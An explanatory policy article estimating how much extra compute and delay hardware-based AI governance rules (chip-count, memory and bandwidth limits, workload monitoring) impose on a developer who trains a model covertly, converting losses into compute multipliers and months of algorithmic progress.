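# Measuring the cost of evading AI chip rules in compute multipliers and months of algorithmic progress

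## Hardware rules for AI training and the price of evading them

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and several proposals for governing AI regulate those chips rather than the finished models. An evader is a developer who trains a model in breach of such a rule while trying to avoid detection. Evasion is often possible, but the hidden run wastes part of its computing power or produces a weaker model. Analysts can express this loss as a factor of extra computing power, and then as the time better algorithms would take to make up that factor.

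### Training, chips and traffic

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for good values for them. The chips first run a batch of text through the model to get predictions (the forward pass). They then calculate how each parameter should change to improve those predictions (the backward pass), and adjust all the parameters slightly. The list of calculated changes is called the gradient. This cycle repeats many thousands of times, over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Serving a finished model to users, called inference, needs only the forward pass.

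A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, since each parameter takes two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, would need about 38 years to do this at its rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

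More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and lawmakers use the FLOP count as a rough proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models above 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds depend on accurate compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU relies on what developers report and has no independent technical way to check it. Hardware rules are meant to fill that gap, because inspectors can count chips.

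Chips that train a model together form a cluster, and the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes data parallelism for policymakers. In data parallelism, the cluster holds several copies of the model, and each copy works through a different share of the data. The copies then synchronise so that all continue from the same parameters. In ordinary training they synchronise at every step, and the amount of data to exchange grows with the size of the model.

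Inference has no such step, because each copy of the model answers its own users without exchanging data with the other copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare the two for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so if a training step lasts ten seconds, each copy has to exchange roughly 10^11 bytes per second with the others. A copy that serves users from 72 chips, at 10,000 tokens per second per chip and two bytes per token, sends out about 1.4 million bytes per second. Training thus needs on the order of 100,000 times as much bandwidth (data carried per second). On a test cluster of two machines with four chips in total, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 1 gigabyte per second between the machines during training and 10 kilobytes per second during inference, which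 is also a 100,000-fold gap. The exact match is partly chance, since the test used much smaller models, but a rule that relies on the gap would still work if the gap were a hundred times smaller.

Data centres connect chips with links of 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times faster than a typical home connection. Until recently, that was reason enough to think that nobody could train a large model on chips scattered over many sites. Low-communication training has weakened this argument by letting groups of chips work separately and exchange updates rarely. Kryś and colleagues report that these methods can make synchronisation up to 500 times less intensive. They also stress that the methods change how a developer can use compute but do not reduce how much a good model needs.

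### Four kinds of hardware rule

The strictest size limit in the literature comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. To make the ban enforceable, states would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100s, whatever chips supply it) and keep it in a monitored facility.

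The limit of 16 chips follows from the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s, running at half their rated speed in a fast 8-bit number format, reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore do small training runs but would find a forbidden one impractically slow. Sixteen H100s also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would be safer in theory but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100. They call their numbers best guesses and allow that the limit might have to fall to 8.

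A size limit also needs a definition of a single cluster, or an owner could split a large one on paper. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together over any network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the figure is 25 because that is slower than the links between AI machines and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Scattered sites that train one model together are already illegal under the third condition, but an inspector who finds one small site may have no way to prove that it belongs to a larger cluster.

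A limit on memory makes such scattered training less productive. The chips at a site have to hold the model, or their part of it, in fast memory while they train it. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. Rahman (2026) found this gap in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* by simulating training over ordinary internet connections. MIRI has since changed its definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that the change cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman works at MIRI, so the proposed rule and the main estimate of the cost of evading it come from the same institute.

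Bandwidth caps are meant to let owners of chips that the authorities already know about serve existing models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a design in which chips sit in small groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow links can carry tokens, but gradients are too large for them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a fixed set of permanently paired chips from an adjustable cap that a regulator can raise or lower according to what the owner is permitted to do. In the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, text, image and video generation all stayed below one megabyte per second once the model had loaded, and a hard limit at that level kept ordinary training from finishing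 in a reasonable time. The cap does not prevent training inside a single pod, and it may not prevent reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that consists largely of inference.

Finally, monitoring is meant to show a regulator what registered chips are doing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that knowing where chips are is not enough without knowing how they are used. They trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. The readings reveal nothing about the model or its data, but they pass through software the owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by using an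 external probe around a chip's power cables. This method distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, though on only one chip.

Most of these hardware mechanisms are still on paper or in the laboratory. Ansari rated 20 of them for readiness and concluded that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof meters inside the chips, are the least mature. Published estimates of how much harder evasion makes training therefore come from simulations and small experiments rather than observed cases.

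### What an evader loses

The most obvious loss from evasion is wasted chip time. Chips sit idle while they wait for data over a slow link, or they do other work that hides the training without improving the model. Gargiulo and Kulp tried several ways of disguising training as inference and found that these reduced training speed, in tokens per second, by 28% to 69%. An evader can compensate by using more chips or training for longer.

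Training can also lose efficiency while the chips run at full speed. Copies of a model drift apart when they rarely synchronise, and averaging their separate updates then improves the model less per operation than calculating each update jointly. In Rahman's simulation, this drift is the main inefficiency in most runs, and between 15% and 90% of the compute's value remains after it, depending on the run. Local-equivalent compute is the amount left after such losses, meaning the compute that a single well-connected cluster would need to match the distributed run with the same model size and data.

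The same FLOP budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Researchers call the balance that gives the lowest error compute-optimal. An evader with little memory at each site may have to train a model that is too small on too much data. In one of Rahman's simulated runs, at 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, the model gets seven times the optimal amount of data per parameter, which wastes more than a third of that compute. Quality-adjusted compute is local-equivalent compute minus this waste. Rahman concedes that the deduction is too harsh when the imbalance is modest, because ordinary developers often deliberately train smaller models to save money on serving them.

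A regulator choosing between a memory limit and a monitoring scheme would thus have to compare a badly proportioned model with a 69% fall in speed, and that comparison doesn't show which rule hinders an evader more. The choice matters because every rule also burdens people who don't intend to evade it, and because a single hidden training run may incur all three losses. Compute can serve as a common scale because an evader can in principle make up for each loss by using more of it.

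The analyst first converts every loss into a penalty multiplier, which is how many times more compute the evader needs than an unhindered developer to get an equally good model. The analyst then estimates how long algorithmic progress would take to cancel that multiplier.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses "algorithmic progress" to mean that better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. If a certain level of capability takes 9×10^24 FLOP today and the requirement falls to a third each year, it will take 3×10^24 FLOP next year and 10^24 the year after. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will therefore have an effective compute of 9×10^24 FLOP relative to today's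 methods.

An evader with a penalty multiplier of 9 who uses 9×10^24 FLOP today gets a model only as good as one an unhindered developer could train with 10^24. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the penalty stays the same, and the evader can use the improved methods, then in two years the same chips will produce the model that an unhindered developer could train with 9×10^24 FLOP today. The rule therefore delays the evader by two years. A faster rate would shorten the delay, and estimates range from about 3× a year in the study that Scher and colleagues rely on to between 16× and 60× in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Even the lower rate weakens a fixed size limit over time. Scher and colleagues calculate that, at 3× a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch also shrinks to a third of its size every year, until ordinary consumer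 computers would be large enough to count. This is why their draft treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

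## Turning lost throughput and lost quality into one compute multiplier

The penalty multiplier M is the product of three factors, one for each way in which an evader loses compute:

M = W × (1/η) × (1/χ)

The waiting factor, W, is the chip time the evader uses divided by the chip time the same operations would take without the rule. Learning efficiency, η (eta), is the fraction of the compute's value that remains after copies of the model have drifted apart. χ (chi) is the fraction that remains when model size and data are poorly balanced. All three equal 1 for an unhindered developer.

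W determines how many training operations the evader gets from a given amount of chip time. Multiplying those operations by η gives local-equivalent compute, and multiplying that by χ gives quality-adjusted compute. If the chips wait half the time (W = 2), η is 0.8 and χ is 0.9, then M = 2 × 1.25 × 1.11, or about 2.8. Because W accounts for waiting time, "compute" in the definition of M has to mean the capacity of the chips the evader ties up, busy or idle. An analyst who counts only the operations that reach the model will leave out W.

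### Time spent waiting

W is the easiest factor to measure, because it requires little more than timing the training run. Contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines connected over the internet. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the machines alternated between about 38 minutes of work and 7 minutes of synchronisation. Each 38 minutes of work therefore took 45 minutes of chip time, which makes W about 1.2.

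For larger models there are only simulations. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) studies DiLoCo, the best-known low-communication training method, and simulates a model with 405 billion parameters to estimate how fast the links between sites must be. With ordinary synchronisation at every step, links of about 127 gigabits per second keep the chips busy half the time (W = 2). If the copies synchronise only every 100 steps, 2 gigabits per second gives the same W, and 34 gigabits per second lowers it to 1.05.

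Work that hides the training counts as waiting too. The worst slowdown that Gargiulo and Kulp measured, 69%, gives a W of 3.2.

W has to be measured against a normal run, because no cluster reaches its rated speed. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that works on verifying AI agreements, cites 38–43% of rated speed for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. An evader whose chips run at 20% of their rated speed therefore has a W of about 2, rather than the 5 that a comparison with rated speed would give.

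### Turning a higher error into a compute factor

Learning efficiency needs a longer calculation because lower efficiency makes the finished model worse. Researchers measure the model's quality by its loss on text it has not seen, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. In an experiment, a distributed run might end with a loss of 2.35 where an ordinary run reached 2.32. To convert that gap into a compute factor, the analyst has to know how much compute an ordinary developer could remove before the loss rose by the same amount.

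The usual basis is a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which remains because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little data. Both shrink as the run grows, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β.

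At the compute-optimal balance for a fixed budget C = 6ND, shifting a little compute between model size and data no longer reduces the error. N then grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), so the two error terms fall at the same rate. The compute-optimal curve then has a single term above the floor:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Suppose the evader uses compute C and ends up with an excess error (the part above E) that is r times what an unhindered developer would get from C. The unhindered developer could match the evader's result with a smaller amount of compute, C′. Setting K·C′^(−γ) equal to r·K·C^(−γ) gives C/C′ = r^(1/γ), which depends only on r and γ.

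Published values of γ differ somewhat. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the original fit. They did not have the data, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original parameter values fit these points badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original authors later confirmed, and partly because of rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28, but the unrounded value is 0.2849, and this difference alone distorts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded original values give γ = 0.155, and the re-fit gives 0.178. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) used the same set of models but fixed the exponent at 1/6, or 0.167, and still obtained a very close fit.

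Since 1/γ is between 5.6 and 6.5, a small excess error is equivalent to a compute loss roughly six times as large in percentage terms. The table gives the compute factor for each fit. Its last two rows apply to a compute-optimal run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Increase in error | Original fit, γ = 0.155 | Fixed exponent, γ = 0.167 | Re-fit, γ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error up 1% | 1.07× | 1.06× | 1.06× |
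| Excess error up 10% | 1.85× | 1.77× | 1.71× |
| Excess error doubled | 88× | 64× | 49× |
| Total error up 1% | 2.2× | 2.4× | 2.8× |
| Total error up 10% | 200× | 320× | 490× |

The choice of γ hardly matters when the excess is 1%. When the excess is 10%, it changes the compute multiplier from 1.71× to 1.85×. The choice matters a lot only when the evader's model is much worse.

Confusing excess error with total error is a much bigger risk. Experimenters report total error, and in a large run nearly all of it is irreducible. At 10^25 FLOP the re-fit predicts a total error of 1.91, of which only 0.095 is excess. A 1% rise in total error adds 0.019, which increases the excess by a fifth. An analyst who reads "1% worse" in a paper and uses the first row of the table would report a compute loss of 6%, when the real loss is closer to a factor of 2.5.

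The columns also change order between the upper and lower rows. The original fit has the lowest γ, so it gives the largest factor for a given rise in excess error. But it also has the lowest floor (1.69, against 1.82 in the re-fit), so more of the error counts as excess, and a given rise in total error is a smaller share of that excess. The floor is hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for theirs, which is nearly a third of the excess at 10^25 FLOP. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which fits the same kind of curve to estimate how much newer methods save, also lists the choice of irreducible error among its main uncertainties.

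Experiments by Charles and colleagues illustrate this conversion at a smaller scale. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four or eight separate copies that synchronised every 30 steps. At 2.4 billion parameters, the error was 2.317 with one copy and 2.351 with eight, a rise of about 1.5%. This rise corresponds to a compute factor of 1.41 with the floor and exponent of the original fit, or 1.45 with those of the re-fit. The floors come from a different collection of text and are only approximate for this one. Charles and colleagues fitted a simpler curve with no floor. Its exponent is far lower but applies to the total error, which gives a factor of 1.35. All three methods therefore give roughly 1.4. Applying the Chinchilla exponent to the total error would mix the methods and wrongly suggest a compute loss of 9 or 10%.

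The right baseline for M is DiLoCo with one copy, which reached 2.317, because an unhindered developer is free to use whatever method works best. Ordinary training, which synchronises at every step, did slightly worse at 2.326. Against that figure, the compute penalty for eight copies is only about 1.25×.

At frontier scale, the conversion relies on extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves of the same form that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest run in each set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by 14× to 146× in the compute needed to reach the same error. This affects converting a gap less than forecasting a model's error, because the conversion compares two points on one curve and much of the uncertainty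 cancels. Some remains because each curve has its own exponent and floor. A factor of 1.4 at 2.4 billion parameters is fairly secure, but the factors for total error at 10^25 FLOP are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two when the gap is small and are less accurate when it is large.

### Rahman's cost model

Rahman starts from nominal throughput, meaning the operations that the chips carry out and apply to training. The model then applies η and χ in the order given above, and η is itself a product of up to four terms:

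η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first, η_H, covers the time between synchronisations. Copies that take many steps alone work from increasingly outdated information, and the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A model with 250 billion parameters that synchronises every 50 steps keeps about 91% of its compute. η_comp covers the slight inaccuracy introduced when sites compress their updates before sending them. Rahman sets it at 0.99 based on Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.

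η_rep is the penalty for averaging updates from many copies that have seen different data. Rahman's illustration is two copies that descend parallel valleys with a hill between them, so that their average may lie on the hill. Finally, η_act applies only if one copy of the model is spread over several sites, which then have to pass compressed intermediate results to each other during every step.

Rahman's cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at an internet speed of 100 megabits per second uses 34 sites with 16 chips each to train a model of 160 billion parameters. The copies of the model synchronise every 19 steps, and η is 0.37. The sites therefore have to carry out 2.7×10^25 operations to match 10^25 on a single cluster. On this first measure the penalty is 1/0.37, or 2.7×, which agrees with Rahman's remark that distributed training at this bandwidth costs about three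 times as much as centralised training.

Most of that penalty comes from the number of copies. With η_comp at 0.99 and η_H around 0.94, η_rep must be close to 0.4. As a rough check, an Epoch AI analyst read the results of Charles and colleagues as a loss of 1.5× in going from one site to eight, and assumed the same loss for each further eightfold increase. This gives 6× for 10,000 sites and about 2× for 34, compared with Rahman's 2.5× for 34. Both estimates rest largely on the same experiments, so they are not independent, but they show how far two reasonable extrapolations can differ. Rahman fitted the terms of η to models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. This run has ten times that many parameters and about twice that many copies, but it is still closer to the data than most of the runs Rahman simulates.

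The second measure adds χ, which is 0.625 for this run, and the penalty rises to 1/(0.37 × 0.625), or 4.3×. χ is below 1 because the model is too small for its compute budget. Spending 2.7×10^25 operations on 160 billion parameters means training on 28 trillion tokens, or 176 per parameter. In the re-fit of the Chinchilla law by Besiroglu and colleagues, the best use of that budget is a model of about 520 billion parameters trained on 8.7 trillion tokens. The smaller model's excess error is 8.9% above the optimum, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.089^5.6, or 1.61, in compute. That makes χ equal to 1/1.61, or 0.62, almost exactly Rahman's figure.

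The same calculation with the original parameters gives 0.96. That fit implies a best ratio of about 80 tokens per parameter at this scale, so 176 looks only mildly excessive, and the penalty for the whole run would be 2.8× instead of 4.3×. The choice of fit matters far more for χ than for γ. The re-fit is the better guide here because its best ratio, around 20 tokens per parameter, agrees with the two other methods in the original study and with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and found that its practical guidance still held.

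The form of the law is in some doubt. It adds the error from a small model and the error from scarce data as separate terms, but *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found evidence that model size and data interact in a way that a plain sum does not capture. Such an interaction would matter especially in a lopsided run.

The choice between the two measures depends on how the unhindered developer would train. M is defined for an equally good model, so it should include χ if that developer would choose the best balance. If the developer would deliberately train a smaller model for longer, M should include only the effect of the evader's additional imbalance. The penalty for this run is between 2.7× and 4.3×, and is closer to 4.3× if the unhindered developer cares mainly about capability.

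Rahman acknowledges that the conversion from error to compute is uncertain above the scale of the original experiments and could be wrong in either direction. Rahman thinks this affects only quality-adjusted compute, and not hardware costs or numbers of sites, because those depend on throughput. That seems too optimistic, because the experiments behind η_rep measured error, which had to be converted into compute to give η a value.

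### Idle chips in the bandwidth table

Rahman's throughput counts operations that chips apply to training. A chip performs none while it waits for data, so neither η nor χ includes its idle time. This makes no difference at most bandwidths, but it completely changes the ranking at very low ones.

The table lists Rahman's cheapest configurations for 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute at five internet speeds. The last column shows M calculated with waiting included, on the assumptions that every run lasts the full 740 days Rahman allows and that an unhindered cluster would reach 40% of its rated speed.

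| Speed per site | Sites | η | χ | η × χ | Hardware cost | M including waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.40 | $2.79 billion | about 260 |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.09 | $118.6 million | 11 |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | 0.37 | 0.625 | 0.23 | $30.7 million | 4.3 |
| 300 Mbps | 23 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.24 | $18.6 million | 4.1 |
| 1 Gbps | 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.44 | $12.9 million | 2.3 |

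Combined efficiency, η × χ, does not account for the cost of the hardware. An evader with 10 Mbps at each site keeps 40% of the compute's value, compared with 23% at 100 Mbps, but needs 3,082 sites instead of 34 and spends 91 times as much on hardware. At 1 Gbps, combined efficiency is almost the same as at 10 Mbps, and the hardware costs less than a two-hundredth as much.

We can infer how much time the chips spend waiting from the number of sites. At 100 Mbps, 34 sites running for 740 days could perform 6.9×10^25 operations at their rated speed. The run needs 2.7×10^25, or about 40% of that, which is normal for a large cluster. The figure is also about 40% at 30 Mbps, 300 Mbps and 1 Gbps, so W is close to 1 in all four rows. At 10 Mbps it is 0.4%, so the chips do useful work for about a hundredth as much of the time, and W is around 100.

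The high efficiency at 10 Mbps is a side effect of this waiting. The run trains a model of 310 billion parameters, close to the right size for its data, and spreads each copy over two sites. The copies synchronise every 4 steps instead of every 19, which presumably explains why 1,541 copies learn more efficiently than 34. Both choices improve the quality of the training but need a lot of communication, which leaves chips idle when the link is slow. Cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mbps therefore raises M about sixtyfold, although a regulator who looked only at η and χ would conclude that it makes evasion easier.

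Rahman's hardware cost includes the idle chips, because the evader has to buy them. It is a reasonable substitute for chip time when runs are of equal length and use the same type of chip, but a poor one when the chip types differ. For example, the 30 Mbps row uses older and cheaper chips, so its cost is about four times that of the 100 Mbps row, although it ties up only two and a half times the computing capacity.

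### What other published multipliers count

Lucid Computing's multiplier, by contrast, counts lost throughput but not lost quality. It is the ratio of chip-hours needed to train the same model on the same number of tokens with and without the restrictions. This includes time spent waiting but assumes that the finished model is equally good in both cases. The evader can synchronise rarely and compress what the sites send, but the multiplier counts only the time this saves. Any harm to learning has to be estimated separately.

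To compare Lucid Computing's number with Rahman's figures, an analyst has to multiply it by 1/η for the training method Lucid Computing assumes, and by 1/χ if the fixed run is badly balanced. Rahman's 1/(η × χ) has to be multiplied by W, which can be calculated from the number of chips and the length of the run, as above. Epoch AI's 1.5× for eight sites covers only the effect of having several copies, so it has to be multiplied by all the other factors. Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowdowns in tokens per second, so their figures belong with W and, like Lucid Computing's, leave out quality.

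Even after these corrections, the figures differ in kind. Lucid Computing resolves every doubtful point in the evader's favour, assuming that communication overlaps perfectly with computation and that machines never fail, and presents the result as a lower bound. Multiplying it by a realistic 1/η raises the lower bound but doesn't produce a best estimate. Rahman's numbers are meant as estimates, and where they go beyond published experiments they are usually pessimistic for the evader. But Rahman also leaves out late or broken machines. The model also assumes that the evader has as much fresh text as the run needs, which at 100 Mbps is 28 trillion tokens. Having to repeat text would cause a further loss that neither η nor χ includes.

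### When the factors multiply

Multiplying the factors is valid only if they all describe the same run. The highest η in Rahman's bandwidth table is 0.82 and the highest χ is 0.95, which together would give a multiplier of 1.3. No run in the table has a multiplier close to that, because the 0.82 comes from a small model trained over fast links and the 0.95 from a large model trained over slow ones.

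Each loss must also be counted only once. The error that Charles and colleagues measured with eight copies already includes the effect of synchronising every 30 steps. An analyst who converts that error into compute and then applies a separate penalty for the interval counts part of the loss twice. Rahman's model keeps η_H and η_rep separate, which avoids double counting as long as the fit has separated the two effects in the underlying data.

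A more basic difficulty is that the factors can change when the evader tries to compensate for them. Suppose W is 2 and the evader doubles the number of sites. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, doubling the number of copies lowers learning efficiency by about another 14%, so the evader needs about 2.3 times the original capacity. Running the same sites for twice as long avoids this extra loss but gives inspectors more time to find them.

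The effect can be much stronger with χ. A single factor assumes that the evader's curve of error against compute runs parallel to the ordinary one, a simplification Epoch AI points out for efficiency gains in general. A memory limit flattens the evader's curve. If each site can hold at most 160 billion parameters and the evader does not spread the model over several sites, extra compute can only go into more data, which does not reduce the error from the model's size. Taken at face value, the re-fitted Chinchilla law implies that no amount of data would let such a model match a compute-optimal run above roughly 1.2×10^26 FLOP. The multiplier for those larger runs would be infinite, even though χ at 10^25 FLOP implies a penalty of only 1.6×. A value of M is therefore safe to use only for the run size at which the analyst calculated it.

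## From a multiplier to months, with four hardware rules compared

Suppose an unhindered developer needs compute C to train a certain model today, so the evader needs M × C. If algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g each year, the evader will need M × C / g^t after t years. Progress has cancelled the penalty once that amount is down to C, which happens when g^t = M. Taking logarithms and converting years to months gives:

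months = 12 × ln M / ln g

The table applies the formula to four penalties, at three rates that span the published estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Penalty multiplier M | g = 3× a year | g = 10× a year | g = 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.9 months | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 4.3 | 16 months | 7.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 6.7 months |
| 350 | 64 months | 31 months | 17 months |

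The first three penalties follow from Rahman's simulated runs under the 16-chip limit, at 10^24 FLOP, 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4's estimated training compute (2.1×10^25 FLOP). The fourth is Lucid Computing's lower bound for its own design.

Doubling M always adds the same number of months to the delay, because ln(2M) = ln M + ln 2. When g is 3× a year, it adds 7.6 months, whether M goes from 1 to 2 or from 175 to 350. At 10× it adds 3.6 months, and at 60× it adds 2.0. An analyst who is wrong about M by a factor of two is therefore wrong about the delay by 7.6 months at 3× a year, however large M is. An error in g changes every delay by the same proportion. Going from 3× to 60× a year divides every figure in the first column by 3.7, which removes 2 months from the top row and 47 from the bottom one.

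All the month figures here are new calculations from published multipliers. Neither Rahman nor Lucid Computing converts a multiplier into months of algorithmic progress, and the conversion does not seem to appear elsewhere in the literature on hardware rules. The closest calculation is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a laboratory whose compute quadruples every year. A laboratory that starts twelve months late can follow the same path as one at full speed, twelve months behind, while giving research only a quarter of the share of compute that the full-speed laboratory does. A factor of four in compute is therefore worth a year of delay, and a factor of 4.3 is worth 12.6 months. The algebra is the same as above, but growth in compute makes up the difference instead of better algorithms.

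### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that M and g stay constant for the whole period and that the evader can use every improvement. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) drops the constant g and models algorithmic progress as dependent on how much compute developers spend on experiments, with new ideas possibly getting harder to find. In that model, a rule that takes chips away from researchers would also slow the progress that the evader is waiting for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a different doubt because it attributes most of the measured progress to larger training runs, which an evader with a fixed stock of chips can't carry out.

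The treaty behind the 16-chip limit would also restrict research on algorithms in order to lower g. Rahman assumes that software would still improve 1.5× a year under the treaty, compared with 3× a year now. If the restrictions worked as Rahman expects, the chip limit's penalty of 4.3 would delay an evader by 43 months instead of 16.

The last assumption is that the evader's physical compute does not grow. If it grows by a factor of k each year, ln g in the formula becomes ln(g × k). An evader who doubles their compute annually while algorithms improve 3× a year offsets a 4.3× penalty in 9.8 months.

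When the penalty is small, training for longer can be quicker than waiting for better algorithms. With M = 4.3, a three-month run would take about 13 months on the same chips, a delay of 10 months rather than the 16 from waiting. With M = 350, it would take 87 years. The runs that Rahman simulates already last 740 days, so making one 4.3 times as long would take almost nine years. Rahman calculates that under current conditions, developers have no reason to train for more than about 4.5 months, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. An evader who needs 740 days for the same number of operations would finish some 20 months after such a developer even if M were 1, and the formula does not include those months.

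### Lag and waiting time

The formula's result can be read as the evader's lag, meaning how long ago an unhindered developer could have trained the model that the evader can train today. It can also be read as the waiting time until the evader can train a model that an unhindered developer could train today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a related distinction by measuring algorithmic progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute.

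Lag and waiting time are equal if the unhindered developer and the evader have the same amount of compute and neither amount changes. They differ once the unhindered developer's compute grows. In Rahman's figures for the present, spending on frontier training runs grows 3.5× a year and compute per dollar grows 1.37× a year, so training compute grows about 4.8× a year. Algorithms also improve 3× a year, so effective compute at the frontier grows about 14× a year.

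If an evader starts with as much compute as the leading developer, has a penalty of 4.3 and never adds a chip, its lag is only 6.6 months at first, because that is how long ago the frontier was 4.3 times lower. The lag grows to 14 months after one year and 21 after two. The waiting time for today's frontier capability remains 16 months throughout. A government that fears one particular capability should look at the waiting time, while one that cares about its lead over a rival should look at the lag.

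The waiting time also depends on how far the evader's compute falls short of the target. Rahman's run at 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute uses 2.7×10^25 physical operations. To match the largest known training run, at 5×10^26 FLOP, an evader with that much compute would have to wait about 48 months if algorithms improve 3× a year. Of these, 32 months come from having less compute than the target and 16 from the penalty. The rule may also cause some of the 32 months, if fear of discovery keeps the evader from adding sites, but M does not measure that.

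### The 16-chip limit, with and without a memory limit

Under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents per unregistered site, the delay depends on the size of the run. The penalty of 4.3, derived above from a run spread over 34 sites, amounts to a delay of 16 months if algorithmic progress is 3× a year. At 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins, Rahman's cheapest run needs two sites and $1.6 million of hardware. Its penalty is 1.3, which amounts to a delay of about 3 months.

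At 10^26 FLOP, the cheapest run needs 4,706 sites and costs $3.8 billion. Its learning efficiency and its balance of model size and data together give a penalty of 12. But the number of sites implies that the chips run at under 3% of their rated speed, compared with about 40% in the smaller runs. Including the time the chips spend waiting, M is about 180 and the delay is 57 months. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to the largest runs but a minor one to the smallest runs that the treaty bans.

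The added limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per site is meant to close part of this gap. MIRI said when announcing the limit in April 2026 that it nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's later paper also estimates that five times as many sites are needed for equal model quality, but it puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

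The number of sites can rise much faster than the cost because each site holds less hardware. The version of Nvidia's older A100 chip that Rahman considers has 80 gigabytes of memory. A site could hold 50 of these chips under the computing limit alone, but only 16 under the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit. Five times as many sites would then contain 1.6 times as many chips in total, which is close to both cost estimates.

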